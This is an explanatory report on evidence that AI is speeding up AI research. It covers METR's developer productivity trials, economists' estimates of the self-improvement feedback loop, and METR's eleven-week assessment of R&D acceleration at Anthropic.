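They also ran a small self-improvement experiment. After some early trial runs, they asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the software and instructions that guided the agents. It made sweeping changes based on single incidents and did not fix the main problems. This was not a fair test of the best available AI, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research.

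Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. An agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still be rejected twice in a row one time in four. The logs are more informative than the number of rejections because they show what went wrong at each stage. The same mistakes appear in all five runs, including two early trials and the run with another company's model.

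A more serious gap is that nobody gave a human researcher the same six days. The original research took months, and a good doctoral student might also fail to write a NeurIPS paper in a week. Kirgis and colleagues argue that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same flaws, since the Claude agents left much of their budgets unused. This is convincing for those two runs, but we still don't know how a person would have done.

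The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own views on how to answer the question. The review of the personality paper remarks in passing that the AI's paper missed the point of the original, which is an odd complaint about an independent attempt. But the objections to hand-picked traits, small data sets and unreadable prose do not depend on the graders' views about how to answer the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that a runaway is imminent, and Anthropic sells the model that did so well in its own experiments.

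### Developers with and without AI

The agents in these experiments worked mostly alone, but METR has also tested what happens when people use AI tools in their ordinary work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

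The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%. Becker and colleagues warned that the result applied to experienced people working on code they knew well, and that later models might speed up the same people.

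The tools are now out of date, but the mistake about time is still a reason for caution about the productivity estimates that AI companies collect from their staff. People who had just done the work were wrong about whether the tools had sped them up or slowed them down.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. METR (2026) published the results but warned readers not to trust them.

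| Trial | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Repeating the trial had become difficult because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

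Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without it and two hours with it. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20. If the programmer withholds the tenth task from the trial, the trial finds no effect. METR therefore thinks the true time savings were probably larger than its figures. The recorded task times had also become unreliable, because some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running.

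METR wrote in its February 2026 progress report that the new data suggest recent models bring "material acceleration". The trial alone does not establish this, because both later intervals include the possibility of no change. The case for a speed-up rests largely on interviews and on the tasks and people missing from the trial.

METR has looked for cheaper ways to measure how much time AI saves. In one test, it took 5,305 records of work that seven of its staff had done with Claude Code, a programming agent, and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures cover only the work that people chose to give to AI, and they depend on the accuracy of the model's estimates. Some of that work may not have been worth doing by hand. For example, using AI to build an interactive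 dashboard that would otherwise have taken days may save a lot of time by this measure, even if the dashboard is worth very little. For its 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, METR therefore asked mainly how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much time they saved.

### A lasting limit or a closing gap

The finding of a 19% slowdown was sound, but developers soon replaced the tools involved. The rejection of the two papers may become outdated just as quickly. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier agents on 461 tasks from published AI papers, and they completed only 0.5% of the full experiments correctly. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study ran hundreds of experiments without help. Anthropic reports that success on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published results from the original code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024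 to nearly 100% within 15 months.

Anthropic thinks research judgement may follow the same path, and has some evidence. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, then asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared the models' answers with the researcher's choice. This copy preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, in 64%.

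With 129 cases, chance could move either figure by eight or nine points. Beating the researchers was also easier than usual, because they had made a mistake in every case. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models seem to be getting better at noticing a poor next step, but this is still far from choosing a good research project and knowing when to abandon it.

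The gaps that closed quickly were in work that a computer can check, and checkable work is easier to train models on. No program can check whether a research direction is good, but AI reviewers might help, since they recognised that the agents' papers were weak. Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether those reviewers would also recognise a good paper, because the reviewers had only weak ones to judge.

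Kirgis and colleagues also cite a test in which Epoch AI researchers let leading models play a complicated board game 30 times and keep notes on what they learned. The models did not improve. This fits the weakness in continual learning and suggests that an agent given six days, or six weeks, may learn less from its failures than a person would.

Developers can probably fix some of the agents' failures by training models to keep to a page limit, use their budget and test an idea properly before dropping it. Teaching them to find a new approach after the obvious ones have failed seems harder, and there is little evidence yet that they are learning to do so. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. If those agents also give up their best ideas on the first day, that would suggest the weakness is not temporary.

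Anthropic also argues that AI progress may not depend much on this kind of judgement. Major new ideas arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which agents already do well. If choosing directions takes only 5% of researchers' time, AI could in principle make research up to 20 times faster without learning to choose them. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the skills they tested may not be the ones that limit AI research. But an agent that chooses directions badly wastes computing power, which may be scarcer than researchers' time.

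## Statistical estimates of the feedback loop

Experiments with AI agents show which research tasks AI can do, but not whether it helps enough to keep progress accelerating without more people and chips. In the growth models, that depends on a few elasticities, which several economists have tried to estimate from the history of software and the limited data AI companies publish.

### Returns to research in software

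If AI did all the research and nothing else ran short, progress would accelerate whenever returns to research were above 1. The simplest way to estimate these returns is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If the effort behind a program doubles five times in a decade while its efficiency doubles four times, the returns are 0.8.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used this comparison, along with more elaborate statistical methods, in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They estimated returns of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Taken literally, these estimates imply that progress would slow down if Stockfish did its own programming, but speed up if a vision system did. Whitfill and Wu call this evidence imperfect and mixed.

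The main weakness of these estimates is how they measure effort. Researchers can time an old program against a new one, but nobody recorded how many hours of thought went into either, so economists count authors, papers or proposed code changes instead. These counts can distort the result. If efficiency in some field doubled four times while real effort doubled three times, the returns to effort would be 1.33. But if the number of authors per paper also rose, so that the total number of authors doubled four times, an estimate based on authors would be 1. Computers also improved over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from better hardware.

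Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers AI systems that could handle all of AI development, from choosing questions to testing new models. Sceptics often point to hardware as the obstacle, so Eth and Davidson ask whether better software alone could keep the loop going. They conclude that it plausibly could, based on past returns to software research. Later that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for these returns, with a middle value of 1.2. If every proportional step in that range is equally likely, the returns have about a 58% chance of exceeding 1, which slightly favours acceleration.

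These estimates concern a future in which the researchers are AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues point out that neither Erdil's work nor Eth and Davidson's implies that software progress would accelerate with a constant number of human researchers.

### Whether compute and researchers can replace each other

Whitfill and Wu studied the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to try to find out whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements. They report 27 firm-years of data, although the periods they list for the four companies add up to 25.

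The method relies on a large fall in the price of compute relative to wages. A company minimizing its costs then buys more compute per employee, and how much more depends on how well compute can replace staff. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

In the baseline version, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58. If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies would use about six times as much compute per employee. At this elasticity, compute and labour would be strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips need not hold back AI researchers.

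The other version assumes that experiments have to grow with the leading models. Whitfill and Wu therefore count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, defining them as research compute relative to the compute used to train a company's models. They estimate the elasticity at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but zero is well within the margin of error. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, and a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips becomes implausible.

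Both versions use the same spending records, in which labour's share of the total fell. Raw compute became cheaper relative to labour and took a growing share of spending, as expected if it substitutes well for labour. The cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because the models kept growing, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as expected if labour could not easily replace them.

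The data are too weak to decide between these readings. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on it in 2024 for every three on training, and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent nine dollars on experiments that year for every one on training, a ratio 27 times as high. The two sources may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, because the method compares changes, but if the true ratio changed over the ten years, both results would be biased.

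The problem is worse for the near-frontier version. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that fixing the ratio of research to training compute makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. This version also accounts for 98% of the variation in compute per employee, but that fit is unimpressive because research compute is set at a third of the training compute used to explain it.

The other figures are also rough. Headcounts include product and operations staff, many wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips some companies were using. Cause and effect are uncertain too. A company may have bought more chips because it had discovered that larger models work better, and would have bought them even at the old price. In the baseline version, that purchase would wrongly count as evidence that chips can replace people.

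Repeating the analysis with different choices did not resolve the disagreement. The baseline version still found that compute and researchers are substitutes, and the near-frontier version still found that they are complements. The near-frontier version seems to address the better question but uses worse data, and neither estimate deserves much confidence. The company records also end before AI did much of the research, so even perfect records would show how compute replaces people, not how it works with AI systems doing research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill call for experiments to settle the matter.

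### A calibration from company data

Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition under which progress accelerates: the product of three elasticities must exceed 1. Applying it requires knowing only how a small gain in capability affects research effort today, whatever the bottlenecks are, so it does not require an answer to the question about substitutes. In September 2026, they gave rough values for the three elasticities.

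Cunningham and colleagues began with the returns to research. An estimate by Ho and others implies that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, triples every year. Research effort combines staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. Staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort triples too. This seems reasonable, because if salaries are a third of costs, staff doubles and compute grows 3.3-fold, effort grows about 2.8-fold. If effort and efficiency grow at the same rate, the returns are 1.

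Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. Models trained with ten times as much compute tend to score about 15 points higher. If a rise of 0.01 points counts as a 1% gain in capability, the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute is about 6.5. They assume that more efficient algorithms raise the score as much as the same proportional increase in compute would.

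They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining factor, the effect of capability on research effort, so they calculated how large it would have to be for the product 1 × 6.5 × x to exceed 1. This requires x to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

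For comparison, they looked at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. At that time nobody had firm evidence that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff surveyed for its report on Claude Mythos Preview thought AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, the product of the three elasticities is about 0.56, and the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

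Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In METR's first trial, AI slowed programmers down, though they believed it had saved them time. The fourfold figure also comes from users of Mythos Preview, whereas the last of the 16 points is a different model, Opus 4.8. And it describes the productivity of staff, who are only one part of the research process. If staff account for a third of research costs and nothing else changes, making them four times as productive raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

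However, 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising. If the first eight points brought no speed-up and the last eight brought all of it, the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Nobody has measured productivity often enough to know how it rose during that period.

### Changing one number

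The 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table applies their condition to each estimate, again assuming that research effort triples every year and that the elasticity of capability is 6.5.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Returns to research | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
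|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, as in the calibration | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of training, in a 2026 estimate | 2.1 | 7% |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a gain of 9% per point is more than enough, and the estimate changes from a slowdown to self-sustaining acceleration. But tenfold progress is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calibration. At 15 points per tenfold gain, better algorithms alone would add 15 points a year. Claude took more than a year to gain 16 points, and Anthropic presumably increased its training compute as well. Tenfold progress therefore probably implies a lower elasticity of capability. With an elasticity of 3.1 instead of 6.5, the threshold would return to 15%.

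The speed of algorithmic progress and the elasticity of capability matter only through their product, the number of points that better algorithms add each year. In the calibration, this is about seven points, which the companies achieved by tripling their research effort. For AI to sustain that pace on its own, a seven-point improvement would have to triple research effort. At 9% per point, it raises effort only about 1.9-fold, so progress would slow the next year unless the companies added people and chips.

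The growth of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out because they did not know how much money it represents. For example, if AI labour makes up 5% of research spending and grows 100-fold in a year while everything else triples, research effort grows about 3.6-fold. If algorithms improve no faster than before, the returns fall to 0.86 and the threshold rises to 18%.

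The elasticity of 6.5 may not apply to algorithms, since it comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. If some algorithmic improvements work only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and others argue, their effect with fixed compute would be smaller. If the elasticity were 4, each point would have to raise research effort by 25%.

### Five to ten times too weak

Ramez Naam, who proposed the square law in 2014, uses newer data in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) to estimate that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. That corresponds to a product of elasticities between 0.1 and 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison gives a value of 0.56, which would have to be only 1.8 times higher to reach the same threshold.

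Much of this difference could come from assumptions about how much AI has raised research effort so far. The table shows the strength of the loop in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration for several possible increases over the same 16 ECI points. The 1.4-fold and twofold increases are the ends of the range technical workers reported in METR's 2026 survey. The eightfold increase is the rise in merged code per Anthropic engineer since 2024, which overstates progress if much of the extra code adds little.

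| Rise in research effort over 16 points | Per point | Strength of the loop | How much stronger it would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 7.3 times |
| 1.6-fold (staff four times as productive, a third of costs) | 3% | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 8-fold | 14% | 0.84 | 1.2 times |

The two lowest estimates fall within Naam's range, and even the estimate based on merged code implies that the feedback loop is too weak. Naam's pessimism about the present therefore looks reasonable. It requires only some doubt about people's reports of their own productivity, not unusual assumptions about how hard AI research is.

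Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the effect of capability without relying on self-reported productivity. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by the value of a better AI researcher compared with more copies of the old one. Epoch AI's work from 2023 implies that one extra ECI point is equivalent to 15–30% more copies. If running AI researchers takes a tenth of research spending, each point adds 1.5–3% to research effort, and the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger, which again matches Naam's range.

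No company publishes the actual share, and the 15–30% combines two studies of different tasks and different generations of models, so the calculation is only a rough guide to what would have to change. If the higher value is correct, the loop would be almost strong enough if AI researchers used half of the budget. If the lower value is correct, it would fall just short even if they used the entire budget, and they cannot get close to that while experiments also need chips.

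Naam argues more broadly that improving AI meets diminishing returns at every step, and that handing all the research to AI would not remove them. He also doubts that full autonomy is close. He reports that in OpenAI's own records, its models succeeded without help on only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and on 80% of those that would take about 15 minutes. July's results were no better than the average for the first seven months of 2026.

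Those records are good evidence that AI cannot yet run a research programme alone. They are weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback loop, because a system that needs help with one task in five can still save its users a lot of work. As models improve, they may need less help, which would raise the elasticity that looks too low today. Naam accepts that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that a conceptual breakthrough could change the outlook.

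The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a sharper change. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from hopeless to excellent within a few years because they could practise on problems with checkable answers. He thinks that once AI matches the best human researchers, each copy would do about 50 times as much work per week as a person. If he is right, productivity data from 2026 would be a poor guide to what happens afterwards. But his argument depends on how much of AI research a computer can check, and the agents whose papers the NeurIPS authors rejected did badly at the part a computer cannot check.

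In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running huge numbers of copies finishes a large set of problems sooner but adds much less to the difficulty of the problems they can solve. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Models that predict an explosion assume far larger gains from the same number of agents. Naam admits that there is less experimental data than he would like.

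Duplicated work matters for every estimate that uses past returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues use the record of human researchers to predict what AI researchers will achieve. Historical returns already reflect the work that human researchers duplicate, but they are too optimistic a guide if a thousand copies of one model duplicate more than a thousand people do. Still, if most progress in AI comes from small improvements, as Hanson believed about innovation in general, a large number of agents could speed it up by solving ordinary problems faster, even if none of them solved a harder problem than before.

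### The rising cost of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas use data on company spending to argue against an intelligence explosion. They accept that AI progress has sped up, but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimate a model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

The growing input needed for each unit of progress is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it sounds, because it depends on the unit. On the ECI, each extra point takes about 17% more effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), so 15 points take about ten times as much and 30 points about a hundred times. This requirement would keep rising even during an intelligence explosion because of how the scale is constructed. An explosion depends on whether each point of capability brings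 in enough extra research to produce the next, which cannot be determined from the compute requirement alone.

The finding that ideas are getting harder to find is relevant, but it does not rule out acceleration. Ideas also got harder to find in chip-making, yet the returns to research there were still about 5.

Garicano and Imas argue more convincingly that if capability has risen mainly because companies spent far more on compute, the acceleration has come from outside the loop and will last only as long as the spending grows. METR's October report on faster progress at Anthropic has met a similar objection. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports the criticism that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. Believers in the economic feedback loop can reply that better models earned much of that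 money.

### Direction and speed

Even if researchers knew the exact strength of the loop, they could not tell from it alone how fast AI would improve. Suppose the strength reached 1.5 and companies stopped adding people and chips. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would then make progress 41% faster if β were 1, but only 11% faster if β were 0.3. If efficiency began by tripling each year, as it does today, the infinite series of doublings would take about two years in the first case and more than six in the second. In practice, as Ord shows, the time needed to develop each generation would stop either series from reaching infinity.

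Economists cannot distinguish between these cases using past data. When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the ratio of those rates gives only λ/β. Returns of 1 could mean that λ and β are both 0.9 or both 0.3. To estimate them separately, economists need a period when research effort changed abruptly, so that they can measure how quickly progress responded. The 100-fold rise in OpenAI's use of coding agents might provide one, if the company published how much its algorithms improved as a result.

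Most versions of the calibration currently put the strength of the loop below 1, between 0.1 and 0.6. These figures come from a handful of companies and combine efficiency estimates from 2024 or earlier with Anthropic staff's 2026 reports of their own productivity. They suggest that a runaway is unlikely to be under way already. They give much less reason to expect the loop to stay weak, because on Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the gain from each extra ECI point only has to rise from 9% to 15% for the loop's strength to reach 1.

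## Measurements from inside AI companies

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied AI research at Anthropic using the company's internal data. Economists who estimate the feedback loop have to guess much of this data from public records. METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason.

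### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether progress had sped up, how much of the speed-up came from AI, and what might soon hold it back. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

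In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi quotes METR's summary of what it saw. Anthropic shared with METR benchmark scores for internal models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, but the list of topics excluded the most sensitive ones.

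In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR admits that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. It also reports that the redacted evidence was often open to several interpretations and that its staff disagreed about some of it.

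Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions meant the company under study decided which evidence outsiders could check.

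### Progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, most of the staff on the project thought the pace was roughly double that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

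The scores include models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Without the unreleased models, the scores could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. Anthropic had calculated that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend line through its earlier models. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the same line.

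A company can produce a jump like that by training an unusually large model, without doing research any faster. Todd suggested this explanation at the time in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, because Mythos cost about five times as much, which implied it was about five times as large. He also thought the jump might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have been behind on the ECI and was catching up.

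The newer models make it less plausible that a one-time jump alone explains the trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redraws METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and finds that the slope after the jump must still be 1.63 times the slope before it. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card (the technical document released with a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

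| Estimate | Progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| dprkay, slope after a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |

All of these estimates are above 1, so progress probably sped up, but the evidence for a full doubling is much weaker. The ratio depends as much on the earlier rate as on the recent one. dprkay puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If Anthropic's old scores understated its progress and the true earlier rate was 20, the ratio would be only 1.45. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because of an unusually slow start.

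The index also favours tasks that are easy to check. In the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani explain that METR's finding may hold only for "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. AECI could therefore rise quickly while models improve more slowly at tasks that are less well specified.

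METR also has reasons to think its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates had recently risen further, and AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### Why the public index looks steady

Epoch AI's public series shows no acceleration since late 2025. The highest ECI score among released models has risen fairly steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year.

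The public series did speed up earlier. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading model in June 2024, scored 130, a gain of only about 3 points a year. Developers then introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, with reasoning models as the main cause. One new technique can therefore raise the pace for years without starting a process that keeps speeding up.

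One reason Anthropic's series can differ from the public one is that the public series follows whichever developer is ahead, while METR's main estimate uses AECI growth for one company. Suppose the frontier advances by 14 points a year, and in that year a company goes from 10 points behind it to 5 points ahead. The company gains 29 points, about twice the frontier's rate, even though the frontier has not sped up. Todd suggests that Anthropic was catching up, which would have this effect.

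METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers partly fits this explanation. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two other explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Release dates also affect the comparison. A company can use a new model in its research for months before the public sees it. If companies hold back their best models for longer, the public series will slow down even if their research does not. The two indices also use different benchmarks, so a point on one may not equal a point on the other.

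The public index is better for judging whether AI progress as a whole has sped up, because one company's recovery can look like a general acceleration in its internal data. But companies use their best unreleased models to help build the next ones, so an acceleration caused by AI might show up in internal data first.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. If Anthropic's pace of progress has exactly doubled, it would still be about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's contribution. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

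There was no control group, because nobody can watch the same company do the same research without AI, so METR had to rule out other explanations for the faster progress. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This partly answers the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. Compute growing at a constant rate, even a high one, can explain steady progress but not why progress sped up. However, experiments also use compute, and faster growth in that compute could have sped up research too.

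Ajeya Cotra (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*) notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is behind most of the continuing acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full version. Outsiders can examine the AECI scores and argue about the trend, as dprkay did. But they have almost no way to check the 80% figure, so it should carry much less weight than the 1.9 figure.

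People still direct most of the research. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In controlled tests, research agents have been much better at engineering than at choosing what to investigate.

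METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiments or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in the result. Twelve months is also short for hardware, since a new chip factory takes several years to build, and a company with enough chips on order for 2027 could still run short in 2030.

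### Reports of twelvefold productivity

Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in October that it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figures come from informal Slack polls, and Infobae reports that METR considered them very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

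If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the researcher is only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Someone who thinks mainly of the half that changed could honestly report a 12-fold speedup.

As METR's first controlled trial showed, people are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. It found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, question framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The company was using the survey to argue that its model was not capable enough to be dangerous, so weak survey evidence can support claims of low capability as well as high.

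Outside estimates are much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast soon afterwards.

Kwa (2026) used the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge to estimate how much coding agents increase research output. He argues that if each line is as good as before, all the standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. In the simplest version, where coding counts for a third of research and the rest is unchanged, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3), or exactly twice the output. The weak point is the assumption that the code is as good as before. Kwa, who works at METR, adds that some of his colleagues disagree with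 him.

Cotra instead asks how much more productive researchers would have to become for overall progress to double. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, and compute growth has not sped up, so algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. If algorithms used to supply half of total progress, they now have to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If labour and experimental compute are equally important, labour has to become about nine times as productive to triple the rate of algorithmic progress. Allowing for a smaller AI contribution, Cotra gets a range of about four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

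Her estimate is close to the 12 that staff reported, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because she starts by assuming that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, which is the claim in dispute. If AI had instead made progress 1.4 times as fast, and algorithms had supplied half of earlier progress, algorithms would have to improve 1.8 times as fast, and labour would have to be only about 3.2 times as productive at first. The figure from the polls would then be far too high. Her calculation still shows that reports of large personal gains are compatible with a much smaller gain for the whole company.

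### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic has published several figures of its own. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes the company's current stage as autonomous agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. It leaves the date open for the next stage, "closing the loop", in which models could build and train their successors.

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's August Risk Report stated that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because models did so well on its best tests that the tests no longer measured improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed even less confidence in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up of just below two times, which it thought more likely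 to be too high than too low, though it also considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. As Cotra summarizes the policy, Anthropic crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

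In September Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models produced the ratings, which is a serious weakness if they tend to overrate Claude's contribution.

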